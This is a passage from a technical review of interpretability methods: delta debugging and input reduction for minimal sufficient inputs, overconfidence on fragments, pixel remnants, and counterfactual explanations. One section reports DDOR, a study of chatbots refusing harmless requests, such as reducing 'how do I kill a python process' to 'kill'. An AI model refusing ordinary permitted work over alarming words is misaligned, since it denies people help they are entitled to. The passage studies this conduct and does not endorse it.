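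On "great cast, not bad", ddmin first tests the left half, "great cast", which is positive, so it discards the right half. It then tests "great", which is also positive, and so reaches the smallest sufficient set in two queries. A pass of backward selection took ten queries and found a larger set. The result depends partly on which half ddmin tests first. If it starts with the right half, it keeps "not bad", finds that neither word is sufficient alone, and stops after three queries.

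The algorithm needs more queries when the words it must keep are far apart. The next table shows its queries for "not really all that bad", except those whose answers are already known.

| Chunks | New texts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "not really"; "all that bad" | both negative, so use smaller chunks |
| 4 | "not"; "really"; "all"; "that bad" | all negative, so leave chunks out |
| 4 | "really all that bad"; "not all that bad" | the latter is positive, so discard "really" |
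| 3 | "not that bad" | positive, so discard "all" |
| 3 | "that"; "bad"; "not bad" | "not bad" is positive, so discard "that" |

That makes 12 queries, compared with 15 for backward selection. The saving depends on storing the answers. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists 28 tests for an example with eight lines of code, and 12 of them repeat earlier ones.

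Zeller proves that an input of $p$ units needs at most $p^2 + 3p$ tests. If a single unit is responsible and every test containing it succeeds, the maximum is $2\log_2 p$. The table compares the methods on a text of 100 words when the investigator can only send queries.

| Method | Queries for 100 words | What the result is certain to be |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | smallest |
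| Every adjacent substring | up to 5,050 | shortest substring |
| Backward selection, first pass | 5,050 | 1-minimal |
| Input reduction, two classes | 100 to 5,050 | 1-minimal |
| ddmin | about 13 to 10,300 | 1-minimal |

ddmin usually needs far fewer tests than its worst case. Zeller used it on a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler. ddmin reduced the program to 77 characters in 733 tests, while the worst-case formula allows for 572,290. Proving 1-minimality can still take most of the tests. For another program, which crashed on an input of a million random characters, ddmin cut the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. An investigator who could run only a limited number of tests could have stopped after the first 494, with an input just one character longer.

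### Reducing programs and prompts

Two groups adapted ddmin to models that analyse source code. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for the shortest piece of a program that a model still flags as vulnerable. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) built SIVAND, a tool for models that predict a function's name or find a wrongly used variable. SIVAND removes either tokens, such as names and brackets, or single characters, and accepts a shortened program if the model's prediction is the same as for the original.

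Because SIVAND compares only predictions, the model's confidence can vary widely during a reduction. In one reduction, the score for the predicted name fell from 1.0 to 0.46, rose to 0.86 and ended at 0.79. Preserving confidence as well requires a threshold on the score, which will tend to leave a longer program.

Most random deletions from a program break its syntax. Suneja and colleagues send the model only shortened programs that compile, while Rabin and colleagues discard programs that don't parse only when the model requires valid syntax. Discarding invalid programs saves queries but weakens the result. If removing a bracket makes a program invalid, the search keeps the bracket without testing whether the model's prediction depends on it, so the final program is 1-minimal only among valid programs.

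The same search works on prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used ddmin to shorten the worked examples in a prompt for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to translate programming requests into logical formulas. A shortened prompt passed if the model produced the same formulas as before for two test requests. For free-form answers, an investigator has to define what counts as the same output before starting the search.

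### Why a search can miss a smaller set

Delta debugging works best when the search is monotone and unambiguous, as Tao and Xue define these terms. The search is *monotone* if adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. It is *unambiguous* if the features shared by any two sufficient sets are also sufficient.

Under monotonicity, every 1-minimal set is also minimal. If a smaller part of the set were sufficient, it would stay sufficient after we added back all but one of the set's other features, so that one feature could have been removed on its own, and the set would not be 1-minimal. One pass through the features is therefore enough, because a feature that was needed when more of the text was present is still needed when less is. We remove each feature in turn and put it back only if the label changes, which takes $p$ queries. On the running example, this finds {not,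 bad} in four queries.

The toy classifier is monotone, because adding words never turns a positive text negative. But it is ambiguous, because {great} and {not, bad} are both sufficient and share no words, so the answer depends on tie-breaking and on which half ddmin tests first. If the classifier were unambiguous, there would be only one minimal set, and it would also be the smallest. Running a search several times with the words in different orders can find more than one minimal set, but it can't rule out others. Repeating the search on the leftover words, as SIScollection does, finds only sets that don't overlap with the earlier ones.

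Natural-language classifiers are rarely monotone, because a word such as "not" can cancel another. "Good" may be sufficient for a positive label while "not good" is negative. A search that keeps only texts with the original label can therefore get stuck at a long text, as input reduction does with "never not good". Here ddmin finds "good" because it also tests each word alone, but it would miss a sufficient pair of words that never formed a chunk.

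Faster versions of delta debugging rely on similar assumptions. Tao and Xue's program estimates from earlier tests how far monotonicity holds and uses that estimate to skip some tests. On software, it took 59.2% less processing time than an established tool and produced slightly smaller programs. *WDD* (2024) describes probabilistic methods whose number of tests grows only in proportion to input length. These methods give 1-minimal results if each element can be removed independently of the others. Even the toy classifier violates this condition, because "great" can be removed only while "not" and "bad" are both present.

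*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging inside image classifiers. Its units are a convolutional network's feature maps (grids of values computed from the image) or the internal vectors that a vision transformer uses to represent patches. The program sets some of these to zero and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. Zero represents absence more naturally here than in a photograph, where a black patch is itself a visible shape. However, the method requires reading and changing the model's activations, so black-box access isn't enough.

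When the units contribute to the output separately, Khadka and colleagues test each one only once and say that the result is still 1-minimal. It may not be if some units count against the prediction. Suppose three units contribute 3, 2 and −4, and the model keeps its prediction while the total is above zero. Removing the first unit makes the total −2 and removing the second makes it −1, so the program keeps both. Removing the third makes it 5, so the program removes that unit. Either of the remaining units would now be enough alone, but the program keeps both because it doesn't test them again.

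### Searches on unstable outputs

Random variation in a model's answers can also cause errors in these searches, because they never restore a discarded chunk. If a shortened prompt produces the right output by chance, every later step starts from a prompt that doesn't reliably work. Alfageeh and colleagues guard against this by running each successful prompt again. They classify the prompt as unresolved if the two outputs differ, and the search doesn't accept it.

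Running each prompt twice catches many lucky results but not all. A prompt that produces the right output in 30% of runs will pass twice in a row 9% of the time. A search that tries 50 such prompts can expect to accept four or five, and accepting even one is an error. Requiring five successes in a row lowers the chance per prompt to about 0.2%, but a prompt that works 90% of the time would fail this test 41% of the time, which leaves the final prompt longer than necessary.

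Another approach needs fewer queries: the investigator searches with few runs per candidate and uses the remaining runs to test the result. For a final set of ten words, the investigator can query the full set and each of the ten versions with one word missing. At 40 runs each, this takes 440 queries and provides estimates of how often the set produces the original output and how much removing each word changes that rate. If the full set falls short of the required rate, the investigator has to go back to the last longer version that meets it and search again from there.

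## What reduced inputs have revealed about models

One way to judge a minimal sufficient input is to compare it with the evidence a person would point to. In 2019, Carter and colleagues did this with their beer reviews, comparing the words their search kept for positive aroma predictions with the sentences human annotators had marked as expressing an opinion on the beer's aroma. The degree of overlap had a correlation of 0.491 with a score for the quality of the human selection, so that score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in overlap ($0.491^2 \approx 0.24$).

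The search was never likely to match the annotations perfectly, because it keeps single words and the annotators marked whole sentences. In one long review, the search found three separate sets of words that were each enough for the prediction, so the overlap also depends on which set we compare. We also can't tell from a poor match whether the network uses the wrong words or the annotators marked sentences it doesn't need.

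### Questions cut to one or two words

The mismatch was far more striking in the 2018 experiments of Feng and colleagues. They ran input reduction on three tasks in which a model receives a pair of inputs, and shortened only one of the two. In the SQuAD dataset, they shortened the question, which a model called DrQA answers by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, a model decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, they shortened the question that a model answers about a photograph.

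The search cut the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". DrQA still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, the search cut "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still returned "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Feng and colleagues cut SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 tokens. The full questions average 11.5 tokens, according to a follow-up study by Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*.

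They then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right, showing one group the full versions and another the reduced versions. The human scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Average length after reduction | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input |
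|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, "implies" | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The models got every reduced example right, but only because the search rejects any deletion that changes the answer. A comparison with randomly shortened texts is more informative. The researchers deleted words at random to make texts of the same length as the reduced examples, and workers chose which of the two versions they preferred. They chose the one from input reduction 53.7% of the time for SQuAD and between 42% and 51% for SNLI, which is close to chance.

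Researchers disagree about what these remnants show. The model may rely on the wrong evidence, perhaps by picking the most prominent phrase in the paragraph regardless of the question. Or it may use the right words when it reads a whole question and behave oddly only on fragments unlike anything in its training. Feng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Training rewards a network for confident answers to sensible inputs but never for low confidence on meaningless ones.

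In one example, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The search deletes "Broncos" first. The question no longer has an answer, yet DrQA's confidence stays at about 0.9. Because only one word is missing, the strangeness of the input is a weaker explanation than the model not needing the team's name, even when it had nearly the whole question.

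The task also encourages this behaviour. Every SQuAD question has an answer in the paragraph, so DrQA could not decline to answer and was not trained to recognise when it should. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common reduced question in SQuAD was an empty one, at 40% of cases. If the answer stays the same without the question, it may just be the model's best guess from the paragraph.

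### Confidence on fragments

If overconfidence produces these remnants, better-calibrated models should produce fewer of them. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Longpre and colleagues tested this prediction with BERT and XLNet, two language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained on questions. Earlier research had found such models better calibrated than older networks, including on unfamiliar inputs.

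The reduced questions were just as short. Across six question-answering datasets, the average question length was 7.6 to 19.0 tokens before reduction and 1.05 to 2.65 after. People still gave exactly the right answer to only 32% of BERT's reduced SQuAD questions and 26% of XLNet's, compared with 82.3% of the full questions and 17% of randomly shortened ones. BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of the SQuAD cases.

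Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration doesn't explain the remnants. I would conclude only that good calibration on average doesn't prevent them. Input reduction keeps the version with the highest confidence at every step, so it selects fragments on which a model is most overconfident. A model could be well calibrated over thousands of ordinary questions and still be overconfident on these few fragments. Feng and colleagues similarly note that a standard remedy, rescaling all of a model's confidence values together, corrects the average without lowering the confidence on particular fragments.

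### Photographs with 95% of their pixels masked

Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran backward selection on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used three network designs (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) and replaced masked pixels with the average value over all images. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep a network's confidence at 99% or more.

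One experiment kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image, about 50 pixels. A ResNet18 trained on full images classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. When the 5% was chosen at random instead, accuracy fell to 10.1%, which is chance level for ten classes. Four people averaged 19.2% on 100 of the selected reduced images, whereas people classify about 94% of the full images correctly.

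For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the researchers used a faster search that requires the network's gradients. The Inception v3 network needed, on average, 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In some images, the remaining pixels suggest that the network used evidence a person can recognise as wrong. For a pizza, the pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table. For a panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky.

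However, the position of the pixels can be misleading. ResNet20's remnants clustered along the bottom edge of the CIFAR-10 images, and Carter and colleagues traced this to how their search broke ties. A remnant made of border pixels shows that those pixels are enough for the network's prediction, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the object in the middle.

### Transfer between models

A reduced input may keep its label because of an accident in one network or because it matches a pattern in the training data. Giving the input to another network trained on the same data helps to separate these explanations. The two networks should agree on the label if it comes from a pattern in the data, but should often disagree if it comes from an accident in one network.

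Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences, 50 from each class, to a network of a different design. It chose the same label as the original network 81.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving one label, so accidents of one network can't explain the agreement. A plausible cause is that both networks learned the same shortcut, since SNLI is known to contain clues in the second sentence that reveal the label without the first.

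Longpre and colleagues compared the remnants by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, with an adjustment for repeated words. For example, "who defeat" and "who the defeat" share two of three words, so their similarity is 67%. Two copies of a model that differed only in their random seed produced remnants with an average similarity of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. Remnants from different model designs had similarities of 26% to 32%. So the remnants depend partly on the data and partly on the individual network.

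Longpre and colleagues then tested whether a shortcut in one dataset could be responsible. For example, they took questions from the NewsQA dataset that a model trained on it had reduced, and gave them to a model trained on SQuAD. Averaged over such pairs, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap in F1 between randomly shortened and full questions. The study's introduction overstates this result by saying that models from other datasets do nearly as well on reduced questions as on full ones. Still, clues peculiar to one dataset shouldn't have helped a model trained on another at all. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret. A simpler possibility is that words such as "who" and "when", which are among the most common in the fragments, indicate the type of answer in any dataset.

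Image remnants transfer poorly between networks. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's remnants to a second ResNet18 trained on the same images, it classified only 25.8% of them correctly, and networks of the other two designs classified 29.2% and 27.5% correctly. Most of what made a remnant sufficient was therefore specific to one trained network. This fits the explanation that models behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers conclude instead that the images contain many different patterns and each network happens to learn its own.

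### What retraining shows

To support that conclusion, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the 5% remnants. A new ResNet18 classified 95.0% of the remnants of test images correctly, while one trained and tested on random 5% selections reached 51.3%. Remnants found with one network design also worked as training data for another. The researchers infer that the remnants contain real statistical patterns and that these shortcuts are present in CIFAR-10 itself.

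I don't think the experiment establishes this, because the choice of pixels can reveal the label. Suppose a search kept a pixel on the left of every image that the old network classified as "cat" and one on the right of every image it classified as "dog". A new network could learn the label from the pixel's position, even if the pixel's colour carried no information. The experiment's search chose pixels to support the old network's predicted class, and those predictions were right 95% of the time. A new network that only recovered those predictions would also score about 95%.

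Another test is to train the odd behaviour away and see what else changes. Feng and colleagues continued the training of their models with an objective that rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs. The training maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where the first sum covers ordinary examples and the second covers reduced ones. The entropy $H$ is highest when the model gives every label the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

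After this training, accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, while the average length of SQuAD remnants grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about Tesla now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human F1 on the SQuAD remnants rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. The models could therefore learn to be unsure about remnants without getting worse at their task, as the overconfidence explanation predicts.

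Longpre and colleagues found that the retrained models did slightly worse on other datasets, whereas we might expect them to do better if the fragments had exposed a harmful shortcut. With a simplified version of the same penalty, F1 fell by an average of 2.7 points, with a margin of 1.1, on twelve evaluation datasets from outside the training domain, compared with 0.2 points on the models' own datasets. Results varied with the training data. The SQuAD model gained 3.1 points on questions designed to mislead it, while the model trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points on the other datasets. These results count against treating every unreadable fragment as a defect to remove, but they don't rule out shortcuts, because a model can learn to give low-confidence answers to "did" and still make no use of "Broncos" in a full question.

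For images, changing the training did help when Carter and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. Its sufficient subsets also grew. Averaging the outputs of several networks enlarged the subsets too, presumably because a few pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for all of them.

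In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a subset of the input's features along with its prediction, a method they call *sufficient subset training*. The training penalises the network for choosing a large subset and for changing its prediction when it sees only that subset. They report that these networks produce small sufficient subsets much faster than a search run after training, with comparable accuracy.

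Masked inputs appear throughout such a network's training, which weakens the objection that its subsets reflect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the two penalties don't require a subset to make sense to a person, and the network could still encode its label in which features it selects. The method also can't show what an existing model relies on, because it trains a new one.

### Programs with the bug removed

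Whether a fragment makes sense is partly a matter of human taste. Suneja and colleagues avoided this problem by working with software bugs, which another program can check for. They trained three kinds of neural network to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or healthy. Then they shortened each vulnerable function that a network had flagged and used the code analyser Infer to check whether the original bug was still there.

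In one example, a loop copies 11 characters into space for 10. The reduced program keeps an empty loop but no longer copies anything, and the network still flags it. This is clearly wrong, because the reduced program compiles and contains no bug.

The researchers measure *signal-aware recall*, the share of all vulnerable functions that a network flags and whose reduced versions still contain the bug. If a network flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions and the bug remains in the reduced versions of 60, its ordinary recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 60%. The table gives the results for the network that reads code as a graph. The other two designs show similar drops.

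| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Share of flagged functions that keep the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet (artificial) | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub projects | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

The near-perfect scores on artificial code were the least trustworthy. On s-bAbI, more than a third of the correct detections persisted after the bug was removed. The functions flagged by the three networks also overlapped by 95.3%, compared with 49% on the GitHub code. Suneja and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks, despite their very different designs, had learned the same quirks of the artificial data.

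They call their measure an upper bound on how well a network captures the bug, because an even smaller program might omit it. I'd be more cautious, since the measure can also be too low. In "great cast, not bad", our toy classifier responds to "great", but backward selection returned "not bad". If "great" were the bug, the measure would count this as a failure to detect it. A network may also recognise both the real bug and an irrelevant quirk. If the search happens to keep the quirk and drop the bug, the measure counts the bug as missed.

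### Fragments that trigger refusals

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It looks for a *minimal refusal-triggering fragment*, a 1-minimal part of a prompt that the model still refuses when given alone. In the paper's example, a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which only asks how to stop a program. The search reduces the question to "kill".

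The search is a form of delta debugging that removes sentences first and then words. A small model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, classifies each reply as a refusal or not. The researchers tested six language models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 3 1B. On average, the search took 10.6 queries per prompt on XSTest, a set of short, safe questions with alarming words, and 17.7 on the longer prompts of OR-Bench.

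Three experts checked 400 of the small model's decisions. They agreed with it on all 200 replies it had classed as answers and on 194 of the 200 it had classed as refusals. Even a few false refusals matter, because the search never restores deleted text.

Zhou and colleagues extracted 994 fragments from GPT-5's refusals on OR-Bench, and a clustering program sorted them into 15 groups. Fragments about illicit activity made up 28.0% and those about cybersecurity 24.5%. Examples include "virus program", "counterfeit documents" and "obtain drugs". The researchers report that all the fragments relate to safety and conclude that the search finds the model's real triggers rather than arbitrary words.

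These fragments are much easier to understand than "did" or scattered pixels. One likely reason is that a chatbot can answer normally when nothing alarming remains, whereas DrQA had to pick a phrase from the paragraph whatever was left of the question. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because OR-Bench prompts are full of sensitive words by design, so randomly chosen fragments might also look related to safety. Feng and colleagues compared their reduced inputs with random ones, but this study doesn't.

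Cutting a prompt down also removes the context that made it harmless. Another of the study's examples is a question about how to create a misleading email for a security awareness exercise, which the search reduces to "create misleading". A model could reasonably refuse those two words alone for reasons that played no part in its refusal of the full request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that different parts of a prompt may trigger refusal in different ways, and describe a fragment as one sufficient trigger, not the only root cause. Rewording only the fragment within the full prompt led the models to answer many of the requests they had refused, which is better evidence that the fragment mattered in context.

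### How much of a prompt's examples a model needs

Reduced prompts can also show how much of an instruction is redundant. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened 1,749 characters of worked examples on turning programming requests into logical formulas. They ran their search on each of the six models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On average, the search removed 65.3% of the characters while the models still produced the same formulas. The lowest figure was 38.4%, for Mistral-Small-24B, and the highest was 87.3%, for Llama-3.3-70B.

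The search removed 72.6% of the notes on how one request relates to the next, but only 45.5% of the text that lists each request's conditions and 42.6% of labels such as "P1". The researchers conclude that models need the logical structure of the examples more than the prose. This is only a tendency, since even the labels lost over two-fifths of their characters and the figures varied widely between runs.

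Larger models generally needed less text. In the fitted trend, the share of text removed rises by 4.3 percentage points for every 10 billion parameters, but there are large exceptions. The search removed 68.2% for Gemma 2, which has 9 billion parameters, and 44.1% for Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion. Alfageeh and colleagues report that a model's "family" explains 91% of the variation in removal, compared with 54% for its size. However, each of the six families contains only one model, run twice, so the 91% mainly shows that a model's two runs gave similar results.

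They also gave each model's shortened prompt to the other five. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced output in the right form, and these matched an average of 78.1% of the expected conditions. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to about 57%. Gemma's prompt of about 90 tokens worked on all five other models, with an average of 96.7%. Qwen-2.5-32B's prompt of about 63 tokens worked on none of them. At the higher temperature, its search stopped at about 97 tokens, and that version averaged 93.4%. The shortest prompts seem to depend on behavior specific to the model that produced them, much as the image remnants depended on one trained network.

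The search rejected prompts whose output changed on a second run, but some final prompts were still unreliable. In ten runs of each final prompt at temperature zero, four of the six models gave the right output every time, and the other two sometimes left out formulas or conditions. At the higher temperature, only three models were right every time. These tests used the same two requests as the search, so they don't show whether the shortened examples would work for other requests.

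## How the nearest input with a different label is found

A reduced input shows which parts of a text are enough for a model's prediction, but not what would have changed the prediction, which a rejected loan applicant may care about more. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling such applicants about a nearby case with a different outcome. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have made the loan if they earned £45,000.

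Finding this case means solving

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $x$ is the original input, $d$ measures distance, $f$ here returns a label, and $y'$ is the *contrast label*, the one we want instead. The choice of $d$ largely determines what kind of explanation comes out.

### Distances in a table

Wachter and colleagues turn the problem into one that standard optimisation programs can solve. They let $f$ return a score, let $y'$ be a target score, and look for

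$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the squared gap between the score and the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, the method solves for $x'$ with $\lambda$ fixed, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. For example, suppose the score equals a single feature that starts at 0, the target is 1, and the distance is $|x'|$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds one half, the best $x'$ is $1 - 1/(2\lambda)$, which gives 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.9 for $\lambda = 5$ and 0.99 for $\lambda = 50$.

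The optimiser can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The optimiser also uses gradients, so the search needs more than black-box access. The model is the "black box" of their title only for the applicant, who can use the explanation without understanding the model.

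To compare changes in different columns, they divide each change by how much that column usually varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of column $k$, the median distance of its values from their median. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000, the median is £30,000 and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, so the MAD is £10,000. The one very high income barely affects the MAD, but it raises the standard deviation to about £29,000. Dividing by the MAD gives a £15,000 rise a distance of 1.5.

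Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce examples that alter only a few columns. Altering one column by 2 gives the same total as altering two columns by 1 each. If we squared the changes instead, the totals would be 4 and 2, so the optimiser would spread the change over more columns.

An experiment with law students shows how much the distance matters. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades (GPA), an entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring the prediction to 0, the average. The table shows the results for one black student whose predicted score was −0.77.

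| Input | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Nearest by squared changes | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Same, with race restricted to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared changes scaled by each column's spread, race restricted | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless, and a GPA of 5.3 is far outside the normal range. Only the last row describes a student who could exist. It also shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that race may still have affected the decision even if the nearest example leaves it unchanged, because one example reveals only some of the model's dependencies.

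The nearest example may also be of little use to the person receiving it, for instance if it would require a student to change race. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different examples in such cases.

### Distances between texts

For text, a common measure is *word-level edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of word deletions, insertions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the original text makes distances comparable between long and short texts.

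The running example, "great cast, not bad", needs two edits, because "great" and "not bad" are each enough for a positive label.

| Words deleted | Remaining text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| great | "cast, not bad" | positive |
| cast | "great, not bad" | positive |
| not | "great cast, bad" | positive |
| bad | "great cast, not" | positive |
| great and not | "cast, bad" | negative |
| great and bad | "cast, not" | negative |

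The other four pairs leave either "great" or the phrase "not bad" in place, so the text stays positive. Replacing words instead of deleting them also takes at least two edits, because "great" and one word of "not bad" must both go, and each edit removes at most one word. The nearest negative text is therefore at distance 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the text's four words. Many negative texts are at this distance. For example, "Dull cast, not good" is as close as "cast, bad" and reads more naturally.

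Deleting words isn't always enough to change the label. The toy classifier labels "bad cast" negative, and no deletion makes it positive, but inserting "not" at the front does.

Allowing new words makes the search much larger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a four-word text has about 120,000 single-word replacements and 5.4 billion two-word replacements. Practical methods try only a small selection of these, so they may not return the nearest example.

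Edit distance also ignores meaning, so replacing "great" with "superb" counts the same as replacing it with "awful". *Embedding distance* compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text, so a paraphrase can be close to the original even if it shares few words with it. But minimising embedding distance alone would favour edits that flip the label while preserving the meaning. Those flips are likely to be the model's mistakes, because a sentiment label ought to change only when the meaning does.

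### Starting from a real example

An investigator who has a collection of texts can search it for a contrastive example instead of writing one. They query the model on each text and pick the one closest to the original that gets the contrast label. Every candidate is a real text, and the investigator can reuse the labels for later explanations. However, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, a review of 66 studies, that the closest available text may not be very similar to the original.

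The investigator can edit the retrieved text to bring it closer to the original. Suppose the closest negative text to "great cast, not bad" is "weak plot, not good", at distance 3. Restoring "cast" gives "weak cast, not good", which is still negative and at distance 2. Restoring either "great" or "bad" as well would make the text positive, so the search stops there. Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version by Gilo and Markovitch, which starts from a training example with the other label and uses the weighted A* search algorithm to reduce the number of edits.

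People can also write contrastive examples, and researchers often use these human-written examples as a standard. In a 2019 project that the survey cites, writing and checking each example took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80.

### Deleting words

A more direct method deletes words from the original until the label changes. Martens and Provost used this on website classifiers to find a minimal set of words whose removal stops a page from being classified as "adult". If no single deletion works, the search has to cover combinations of words, and a 100-word text has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

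Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, avoid querying every combination by reusing one random sample. Their program, FRED, makes about 3,000 copies of the text and replaces each word in each copy with probability one half. The replacement is either a mask token or a random word with the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, such as "awful" for "great". For any set of words $c$, FRED then computes

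$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in I_c} f(x_i),$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence in the original label, $I_c$ is the group of copies in which every word of $c$ is gone, and $n_c$ is the size of that group. FRED returns the smallest set that lowers the average confidence by a chosen fraction, 15% by default.

Removing the set that FRED returns may not flip the label. In the running example with masking, half the copies keep "great" and a quarter of the rest keep both "not" and "bad", so the toy classifier labels 62.5% of the copies positive. Among copies without "great", it labels 25% positive. This drop of 37.5 points is 60% of the average, so FRED would return "great" alone, even though deleting only "great" leaves the text positive. FRED would return a pair that flips the label, such as "great" and "not", only if the investigator set the required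 drop above 60%.

FRED separately lists, as contrastive examples, the copies with the fewest changed words that received another label. In the paper's example, a model labels "poor drinks, decent food, great service" positive. With a required drop of 50%, FRED returns the set {decent, great}, but each contrastive example changes only one word. Replacing "great" with "awful" changes the label, as does replacing "decent" with "bad".

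These examples are likely to be close to the original input only when the text is short. If each word of a 100-word review has an even chance of being replaced, a copy has 50 changed words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Even the least altered of 3,000 copies will usually have about 33. Lowering the replacement probability would produce closer copies, but fewer of them would flip the label.

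The main experiments of Lopardo and colleagues test FRED's word sets and importance scores, not these nearby copies. On film reviews, masking the words that FRED chose lowered a RoBERTa classifier's confidence by 0.249 on average, compared with 0.219 for LIME and 0.228 for anchor rules. But FRED chose 6.9% of the words and the other two methods chose less than 4%, which could account for the difference.

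### Masking words and refilling the gaps

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) produces closer and more fluent examples by training a language model, called the editor, to write the replacements (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*). The editor is a version of T5, which was already trained to fill gaps in text.

In the first stage, the editor learns what wording tends to go with each label. The program takes texts from the classifier's training data, masks 20% to 55% of each and puts the text's label at the front. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that most influence the label, and masks those. The editor then learns to restore the missing words. In a review marked "negative", for example, it should learn to fill a gap with words such as "awful".

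The second stage edits the text that the investigator wants to explain:

1. The program puts the contrast label at the front, masks the most influential words, and has the editor write 15 versions.
2. It runs the classifier on each version. A *binary search* adjusts how much to mask, between 0% and 55%. Such a search starts in the middle, at 27.5%. If a version gets the contrast label, it tries about 14%; if none does, it tries about 41%. It makes four such attempts, halving the step each time.
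3. If no version has the contrast label, a beam search keeps the three versions to which the classifier gives that label the highest probability, and edits each of them again. The program stops after three rounds.

The first round takes up to $4 \times 15 = 60$ classifier evaluations and each later round up to 180, so one explanation can require 420. Explaining a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

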